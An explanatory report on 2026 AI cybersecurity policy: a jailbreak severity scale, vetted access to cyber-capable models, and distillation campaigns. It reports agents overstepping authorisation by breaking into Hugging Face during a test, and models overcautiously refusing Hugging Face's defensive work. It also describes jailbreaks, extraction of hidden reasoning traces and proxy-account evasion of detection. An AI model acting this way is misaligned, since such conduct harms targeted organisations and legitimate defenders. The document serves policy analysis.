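The scorer starts with capability gain. If that score is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the scorer adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. The scorer may use judgement to raise that level, for instance if the jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes worse in combination with another, but may not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a jailbreak that yields a database attack of the sort found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

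In the draft's Log4Shell example, these rules rate the same behaviour differently depending on when it happens. If a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021, the capability gain is large, so the scorer goes on to the other axes and the jailbreak gets a more severe rating. Today every scanner can find the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the scoring stops at CJS-0.

A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, so a jailbreak that could find only Log4Shell would have lost points in 2021 despite the enormous damage it could do. The draft therefore lets the scorer raise the level when a jailbreak reveals a new, hard-to-find and critical flaw in widely deployed software.

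A rating can also become too low over time. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps secret can score zero for discoverability, but it would get the maximum score the day someone posts it online. Ratings therefore need dates, and someone has to revise them.

### Problems with the scale

Adding the scores makes some sense if each point multiplies the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every point makes a jailbreak three times as dangerous. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes is then 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times as dangerous as the baseline, and so is one that scores 1 on each of the four axes. Both total 4, which correctly reflects their equal danger. But if a point of capability gain multiplies the danger by ten and the other points still multiply it by three, the first jailbreak is 10,000 times as dangerous as the baseline and the second only 270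 times, though both still total 4. Anthropic cites no data to show that a point represents the same increase in risk on every axis. Such data would be hard to get, since few jailbreaks have led to attacks whose damage anyone has measured.

The baseline, meaning the tools an attacker already has, matters even more because it can reduce any score to zero. The draft includes tools such as scanners and publicly available exploit software, but doesn't specify which AI models count. For example, it leaves open whether to count a rival model that can do the task only after being jailbroken itself. Counting such models, including those FAR.AI broke for under $300, would lower the severity scores of jailbreaks everywhere, while excluding them would make the scale overstate how much attackers gain.

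The scale would not have resolved the dispute in June. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass provided no capability gain and would rate CJS-0, even though Moussouris found it easy. An official who believed the technique could unlock harder tasks would rate it higher. But the two sides would have known they disagreed about capability gain, and could have run an experiment like thezvi's.

Developers have an interest in low scores. The floor rule prevents them from arguing a calculated level down, but not from giving low scores in the first place. Anthropic's draft doesn't say who should do the scoring. The company has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, but Anthropic would presumably decide which ones are significant. An outside scorer would help, provided they could test the unrestricted model.

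The draft also sets no level at which a developer should withdraw a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. A government could use the same ratings but set a much lower threshold for a recall.

### Reception by industry and government

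Kumari's *Explained* reports that other developers have taken up the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum later published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. The forum's framework rates capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from zero to three, and its baseline also moves as tools improve. One difference is that capability gain sets a maximum as well as a minimum for the final rating. This should prevent an easy, well-known jailbreak of little value to attackers from being rated high just because its other scores add up. The forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

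Some earlier scales leave out uplift. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score out of ten based on how many companies and models a technique affects, how many subjects it works on and how good the answers are. A jailbreak that gets the same stale information out of every model could score well on 0DIN's scale and zero on Anthropic's. Outsiders can check the 0DIN score more easily because it does not require estimating what attackers can already do.

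Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the June bypass was minor at most, though Techzine admitted knowing little about the specifics. The article was more critical of Anthropic's ambition to write rules for the whole industry.

US officials have not committed to either scale. At the July hearing, Kessler named the president's June executive order as the current framework for frontier models. Under the order, developers can voluntarily share models with the government up to 30 days before release. He added that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't do so. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies.

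## Vetted access to full cyber capabilities: Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

Safeguards like those on Claude Fable 5 stop penetration testers along with intruders. To reduce this problem, Anthropic and OpenAI offer vetted access. Anthropic reserves Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, for customers it has checked in advance.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*, the public version reviews code for security flaws but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real. Approved organisations can get fewer refusals through Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for defenders.

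### Project Glasswing

Anthropic at first offered only vetted access. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

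The aim was to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The maintainers have since repaired both.

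Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June. That suggests the model was useful, but the figure doesn't measure how many flaws were repaired. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

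### How long the head start lasted

The best independent evidence about these models comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which a model has to complete a 32-step attack, from scouting the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours for the attack.

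Mythos Preview finished the simulated attack "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. No earlier model had finished it. AISI reports that in May a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the newer version's higher score on "The Last Ones" could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of the nine total successes about 18 per cent of the time.

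OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close behind. AISI first reported that it finished 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and later reported 3 of 10. The highest result so far is 7 of 10, which OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship before Astra, on a page promoting its security products.

The simulation is easier than many real attacks. The model starts with access to a small network, and AISI says its simulations have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results are therefore better evidence of the danger to a neglected office network than to a well-defended bank.

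Even so, they weaken the case for keeping Mythos Preview from the public. AISI published its first GPT-5.5 result about three weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing, and The Decoder noted that GPT-5.5 was already available in ChatGPT. AISI also needed only six hours to develop a jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to comply with every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

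An attacker might therefore have got similar help from a public model. But Glasswing was mainly about finding flaws, and finding one that experts have missed for 27 years is a different task from attacking an undefended network. The partners may have kept a larger lead in finding flaws.

Open-weight models further limit the head start, because nobody can vet their users. In its 2025 tests, AISI found them 6 to 10 months behind the frontier, and in later tests it found a smaller gap. AISI cautions that these results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

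### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI bases its restrictions on its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that requires stronger precautions as models become more capable. OpenAI has treated some models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* describes High models as ones that could eventually help with complex intrusions or with developing zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's makers.

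The next level is Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches it by meeting either of these conditions:

- With no human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems that are in real use, and write working exploits for them, from the mildest to the most severe.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks against hardened targets when given only a general goal.

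In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, which it had not done for any earlier model.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits, compared with 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. These flaws became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cut-off of 30 April. Astra took control much more often than Sol, and it also found and used two zero-day flaws during the test.

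OpenAI also had experts lead tests against hardened software. Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox, the sealed-off area that contains web pages, and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

This evidence is strong but does not quite match the definition. OpenAI describes successes against a browser and an operating system, while its exploit condition requires "many" critical systems. OpenAI also doesn't say how much help the model got from the experts who led the tests. It may have more evidence than it published, and a cautious designation is sensible because releasing a Critical model with weak safeguards could do great damage.

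An outside test supports this. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to run Astra on challenges built from real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38 per cent), while Sol solved 34 (15 per cent). That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show where the Critical threshold should be.

### What followed from the designation

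The framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as after release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring of everything the model does internally. For outside users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful cyber requests, and a wider range of dual-use requests from accounts the company considers high-risk. It also added monitors that stop the model if it seems to be acting without permission. Restricting users does not prevent a developer's own agents from acting without authorisation, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

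On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol refused 59 per cent. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, points out that Astra therefore complied with 8.5 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's classifiers and account reviews may catch someone who keeps trying. Still, a high refusal rate offers limited protection against a persistent attacker unless these other safeguards work.

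OpenAI admitted that the safeguards would also stop some legitimate defence, and warned that they might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, ChatGPT users may be able to review the interrupted action and continue, but tasks run through the API stop.

OpenAI kept the restrictions when it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and tightened the safeguards for higher-risk cyber requests. It again rated the model Critical. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model scored 22 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the newer V8 test.

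GPT-6.2 Sol, the everyday model released with GPT-6.2 Astra, is also Critical, and it costs a quarter as much. Capabilities that OpenAI first reported in its flagship on 1 September had reached this cheaper model within eleven weeks, so vetting that began as an exception for one model now affects OpenAI's ordinary products.

### How vetting works

Both companies offer tiers based on a customer's work. Anthropic introduced its three tiers in October 2026 and said that Glasswing members would move to the highest.

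| Tier | Who may apply | Work it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that flaws are real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing, developing exploits and attack tools |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Testing critical infrastructure, such as power grids and flight systems |
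| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work with fewer refusals on some models, but not on Astra |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing and exploit development, including on Astra |

Individuals applying to Anthropic need a paid plan and government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. Every tier includes recent Mythos models, so an independent researcher can now get access to one for defensive work, which Glasswing did not offer in April.

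Red Team Access requires more evidence. A penetration testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm with neither needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. Firms must also attest that they do background checks and control their staff's devices. The target for a decision is two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

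OpenAI asks individuals to have a paid plan, prove their identity and use a physical security key, a small device for signing in. It also considers the intended use, the risk and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Neither completing the checks nor buying a contract guarantees approval.

After approval, administrators still have to assign access to particular staff or projects in most of Anthropic's business products and in OpenAI's. OpenAI's newer models also keep their standard safeguards unless the user turns Daybreak on for the request. These steps limit the damage if someone gets into an account that doesn't need the extra capabilities.

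The tiers differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or linking several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 per cent of them under standard safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model that requires Red access, complied with 95.0 per cent. Blue access removed Sol's external filters, but the model's training still led it to refuse almost all the requests. The test measured willingness, so it doesn't show how many of the answers worked.

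OpenAI had planned to extend Astra's advanced capabilities to Blue users after a trial with a small group, but as of late November 2026 it still offered them only through Red. The same applies to GPT-6.2 Sol. Blue does reduce refusals on the older GPT-6 Sol, so defenders with Blue access have to choose between a newer model and one that refuses less often. Red users can also apply separately for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI released in November. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

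Both companies forbid some requests in every tier. Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference, as well as any request with a stated malicious intent. OpenAI forbids work on systems that the user neither owns nor has permission to test. By default, neither company lets customers pass their access on to clients. For example, a security firm that wants to use its Anthropic access for client work needs separate approval.

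Anthropic normally requires everyone in its programme to accept data retention, which lasts 30 days for Mythos models, as for Fable 5. People review what its automated systems flag. But some organisations with an existing exemption can take part without any retention, which leaves less evidence if an employee misuses their access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a plan to store the data on the customer's own infrastructure instead and run automated checks on it there.

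### Small defenders and other countries

Vetting favours organisations whose credentials make them look trustworthy. A large bank has a security team, certificates and staff to fill in the forms, while a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have none of these. Individuals can't apply for either company's exploit-development tier, however skilled they are.

Uneven access across countries adds to the problem. Anthropic's June expansion of Glasswing covered organisations in more than fifteen countries, so most countries probably had no participating organisations. US organisations were the first to regain Mythos 5 after the June suspension. Hospitals outside the chosen countries were still open to attack but had to wait for other people to find the flaws in their software.

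When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its response, but they refused, so it used an open-source Chinese model instead. Forlini attributes the refusals to overly cautious safeguards. The incident also shows a weakness in any system that requires companies to apply for access. A company may not know it needs access until it is under attack, and even a two-day review is slow by then.

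The companies have responded by widening access to the results of defensive work. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a patch or a security alert, so users cannot ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. OpenAI promised a $1 billion initiative to subsidise tools for defenders of critical infrastructure, according to exchange4media's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, as worries around AI capabilities grow*.

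Returning only patches works well for a small company that wants to repair its own code. It helps much less with penetration testing or with an intruder already in the network. It also carries some risk, since attackers can build exploits from published patches.

### Stolen and misused access

Attackers have reason to target vetted accounts, which give access to a model that will write exploits, so both companies have added security requirements for them. OpenAI's physical keys make it hard to log in with a stolen password. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to use multi-factor authentication and to replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will stop accepting long-lived keys in that tier.

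A seven-day limit could have helped against the suspected ShinyHunters member who used a victim's stolen key for about three weeks, because the attacker would have needed to steal a new key at least twice. But a week is still a long time when AI agents can carry out most of a breach themselves, so fast detection also matters.

Account security doesn't protect against dishonest customers, or against an honest firm's employee who decides to sell an exploit. Background checks and limits on the number of users reduce that risk. Anthropic also requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, but it can't check from the conversation whether this is true.

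Vetting makes misuse riskier for the user, because someone who has shown a passport has more to lose than someone with a disposable email address, and investigators know whom to look for. Neither company has published how often vetted users break the rules, so it is hard to say how well vetting works.

### Who decides

Under these programmes, private companies choose which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Selective access also lets the companies make money from a capability they consider too dangerous to sell openly. OpenAI sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, according to Forlini.

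Anthropic has a further conflict of interest because it sells Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and can run on Mythos 5, and also decides how much access to give security companies whose products may compete with it. Anthropic has invited such companies to build Mythos 5 into their tools, which suggests that it does not want to shut them out. But they would still depend on Anthropic, which can narrow or withdraw their access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

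The companies can reply that somebody has to choose, and that they know their models best. Publishing the criteria, as Anthropic now does in some detail, makes favouritism harder. Letting rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the company would make it harder still. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, but it also decides the second application.

A government could decide who gets access instead, and the US government already takes part in decisions about Specialized Access. This gives a public authority some say over the most dangerous work. It is less reassuring for a power company in another country, which would depend partly on the US government for permission to test its own grid at that level. Anthropic says most operators of critical infrastructure need only Defense Access, which doesn't require government review.

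## The 2026 distillation campaigns against Claude and OpenAI's models

A developer can vet every customer and still lose control of a capability if someone trains another model on its model's answers. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI accused several Chinese AI companies of doing this on a large scale. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can check little of it.

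### Anthropic's accusation in February

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and the model's answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It said the companies used proxy services, which resell access and spread the traffic over many accounts, replacing each one that Anthropic bans. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

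MiniMax mainly sought Claude's skill at programming and at using software tools in multi-step tasks. Moonshot wanted the same skills, along with data analysis, computer vision and the ability to operate a computer. It later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek's smaller operation collected step-by-step reasoning and had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Such grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek also had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to use these to train its own models to steer users away from censored subjects.

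Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to its company with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It also compared MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

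That quick switch is weak evidence by itself, because many ordinary customers also try a new model on its first day. The matches with named staff are much stronger evidence, if the data are as Anthropic describes them. Employees' private use of Claude doesn't explain hundreds of coordinated accounts.

### The campaigns of the following summer

OpenAI described a similar campaign on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The company says the operators were after protected reasoning, its name for the reasoning traces it hides from users. They manipulated the models into revealing the text, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases.

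The activity began at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests with a suspicious pattern from more than 4,000 users. It then found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users and shut down the whole cluster by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether all the operators belonged to one group.

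OpenAI said the 16,000 requests had not necessarily succeeded. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* says that OpenAI did not disclose the success rate, the models involved or the number of users with links to Moonshot. The episode shows a coordinated attempt to get the traces, but not how much training data anyone obtained.

Anthropic returned to the subject in its September report on misuse, with accusations against seven Chinese companies. Anthropic gave totals for five of them:

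| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collected Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges for training |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with selected customers' requests |
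| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Extracted reasoning and had Claude clean it up for training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |

The totals cover different periods, so they don't show which company queried the models most intensively. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek averaged over 860,000 exchanges a day, compared with about 250,000 for Moonshot. The five totals add up to roughly 190 million exchanges, compared with 16 million in February, though some of that increase may come from better detection. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June, when it counted 28.8 million conversations through 25,000 accounts.

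Anthropic says that in one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and showed the customers Claude's answers. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi models. Forwarding requests is closer to selling a competitor's product under one's own label, and becomes distillation only when the company trains a model on the saved answers. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges, so some of the 300,000 may not have become training data.

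The forwarding also exposed the customers' data. One customer, whom Anthropic believes had links to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person. An engineer revealed working passwords for the systems of several large Chinese companies. The customers had chosen a Chinese model and had no way of knowing that an American company was receiving their data.

### Why copiers want reasoning traces

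A trace gives the student model far more to learn from than the answer alone, because the student learns from every token of the teacher's text. A numerical answer to a maths problem may be only one or two tokens long. A trace of 2,000 tokens gives the student 2,000 predictions to practise, covering the choice of method, the wrong turns and the corrections. A student that sees only the answer has to work out for itself how to reach it.

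Distillation can also improve a model in subjects that the copied conversations don't cover, because a model uses its general reasoning ability in nearly every task. Anthropic says that in its experiments, distilled models became more capable in biology and cybersecurity even when the training data contained little about either. OpenAI's study of student models found that they usually gained more cyber skill from exact traces than from summaries, at least at first.

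In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in June 2026, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, guesses that developers struggle to keep the traces hidden because reasoning models have a deep tendency to write out their reasoning, and that removing this tendency completely would make them much less intelligent. If he is right, developers have to choose between protecting a model and selling a good one. Tom's Hardware reports that outside researchers confirmed the weakness in July by recovering hidden reasoning from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that they could no longer do so after the companies had acknowledged their report.

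### How developers recognise a campaign

A single request often can't be identified as part of a distillation campaign. Anthropic published an example, similar to prompts it saw in large numbers, that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with "complete and transparent reasoning". A market researcher could have good reason to write the same prompt. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

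Counting the requests from each account doesn't help much either. In OpenAI's two-day spike, the average user sent about four suspicious requests. Moonshot's forwarding averaged about 56 requests per account over ten days, or fewer than six a day. A programmer can send that many in a morning, so any limit low enough to stop these accounts would also have stopped a large share of paying customers.

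Developers therefore look for links between accounts. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic noticed identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, as if someone were distributing one workload over many accounts. One pool of accounts that Alibaba used had disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and proxies that made the traffic appear to come from private homes. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) also recommends looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for personal subscriptions with the traffic of a whole company.

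Each of these signs has innocent explanations. A firm's employees may share a payment card and an office network and all start work at nine. A travel company's chatbot sends the same instructions with every customer's question. A start-up may use its full allowance on the first day because it has just launched a product.

Several signs together are much stronger evidence than one. As an invented example, suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a campaign, and one sign appears in half of campaign accounts but only 1 per cent of ordinary ones. An account with that sign has about a 5 per cent chance of belonging to a campaign, so banning it would usually be a mistake. If the account also has a second sign that is just as common in each group and independent of the first, the chance rises to about 71 per cent. With a third such sign, it exceeds 99 per cent.

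This calculation is too optimistic because it treats the signs as independent. People who share an office network are also likely to share a payment card, so the second sign adds less evidence than it appears to. Concealment is a better clue, because a large firm with heavy traffic normally has a contract in its own name, while someone copying the model needs hundreds of accounts that look unrelated. But some people hide behind a proxy only to use Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell it, which violates Anthropic's rules but isn't distillation.

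### Honest work that looks like distillation

Some legitimate customers use models in the same ways as someone trying to copy them. A hospital might have a model write thousands of invented patient messages, known as synthetic data, to test its appointment system without using real ones. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and a company might do the same with its own chatbot's answers to find out which ones annoy customers. A researcher evaluating models might send the same thousand questions many times with small changes and ask for an explanation each time.

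In all three cases, the requests are numerous, repetitive and concentrated on one skill. The important difference is how the customer uses the answers, which the developer usually can't see. For example, the same grades could help one company repair its chatbot and another train a competitor to Claude.

Developers also encourage some distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) says developers may authorise distillation to adapt a model to a field such as the life sciences, and the brief aims not to discourage such uses. According to Techzine, OpenAI gave developers instructions in October 2024 for distilling its leading models through its API. CNAS (2026) cites Black Forest Labs, which distilled its best image generator into smaller open-weight versions.

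Unauthorised copying also happens outside China. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert calls distillation through closed APIs a long-standing grey area. He says that Ai2 distilled its Olmo models from a mixture of open and closed ones, and that Elon Musk's company xAI distilled from OpenAI. Whether a particular use is allowed depends on the contract. This doesn't excuse stolen credit cards or thousands of false identities, but the objection to those is about how access was obtained, and it would apply whatever the accounts were used for.

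### Denials and doubts about the evidence

Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said that month that it was "too early" to judge whether Moonshot had copied from his company. Moonshot's denial came before OpenAI and Anthropic published their September accounts and concerned only one model, so it doesn't address the claim that Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude. Zhipu did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's claims in October.

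China publicly rejected the American allegations. It also promised "countermeasures" if the United States used them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports.

Lambert doubted the accusations for a different reason. He wrote in June that Anthropic's claims were not transparent enough "to be fully believable", because the company gave too few facts and did not explain why it couldn't prevent the copying. He also wanted to know whether the Chinese companies had obtained hidden reasoning or had only paid for ordinary answers. If they had only paid for answers, he had little sympathy for the American developers, even if the customers were breaking the terms.

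His criticism applied even to Anthropic's report, which Toner had told the Senate in April was the most detailed of those by the three leading US developers. Anthropic had presented its February post as a way to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the matter, but it published only totals and descriptions, not the records behind them.

The September report partly answers Lambert. Anthropic gives dates and account numbers, describes how several companies collected and processed the data, and says that some of them did get hidden reasoning. But readers still have to trust Anthropic on the most important step, linking accounts to companies. They have to trust OpenAI on this too. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the connection to Moonshot.

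Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the exact clues would help copiers avoid leaving them. But an independent auditor could examine the logs in confidence and report whether they support the attribution. This would be particularly useful because Anthropic has both a political and a commercial interest in the answer. It supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and argued in February that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much any model improved, so it can't establish that claim.

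In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Some of the details are inconsistent, which makes the advisory less convincing as independent confirmation. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5's release would still fall outside the period they give.

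They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available for only three days in June and then from 1 July, and Moonshot was already defending K3 in July, so it would have had little time to use the data. In its report of the same month, Anthropic mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, an attempt on Fable by Zhipu. The agencies may have sources that Anthropic lacks, but these details are a reason to treat the advisory with caution. It is also unclear how much of the advisory repeats what the companies told the government.

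Large-scale copying very likely took place. Two competing developers describe similar methods, and the outside researchers found that the hidden reasoning could be extracted. The attribution to particular companies is plausible but harder to assess, and the public evidence is least informative about how much the copying helped them.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic first responded in February by building classifiers to detect suspicious traffic and checking more carefully who was opening educational, start-up and security research accounts, which copiers had often exploited. When classifiers flag a request to Fable 5 as distillation, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, as it does for flagged cybersecurity requests. This keeps copiers from training on the strongest model's answers, but does little to protect the models they mostly used. Alibaba collected reasoning from Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and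 Zhipu collected it from Opus 4.8, the fallback model.

On 12 October Anthropic said that stronger defences had reduced the reasoning data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, with a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic compared the robustness of the defences to that of its safeguards against biological weapons.

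KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes three layers of defense. Anthropic restricts where hidden reasoning can be reused, so that copiers can't freely move it between conversations, models or accounts. It uses two classifiers to detect attempts to extract that reasoning. It also combines signals from many accounts to find the network behind them, and has sometimes banned a network within two hours of a campaign starting.

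Anthropic has since widened its restrictions on reuse. It says on a help page that for several recent models, including Fable 5.2, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it. This makes collected transcripts less useful once Anthropic bans the account that produced them. It also protects honest users who share a transcript without realising that it contains encrypted private information.

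Some customers had to change their software to fit the new rules. Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for certain requests that its filters block before Claude answers, to make repeated attempts expensive. It charges only where it estimates the filter's error rate at below 0.1 per cent. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a customer who sends a million harmless requests a day could have 1,000 of them blocked and be charged for them. Customers who run evaluations or produce synthetic data would probably have a higher proportion wrongly blocked, because their requests look the most like those of someone trying to copy the model.

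The charge for blocked attempts also works poorly against thieves. Anthropic says proxy services often use stolen payment cards and API keys belonging to legitimate companies, in which case the victim may be billed.

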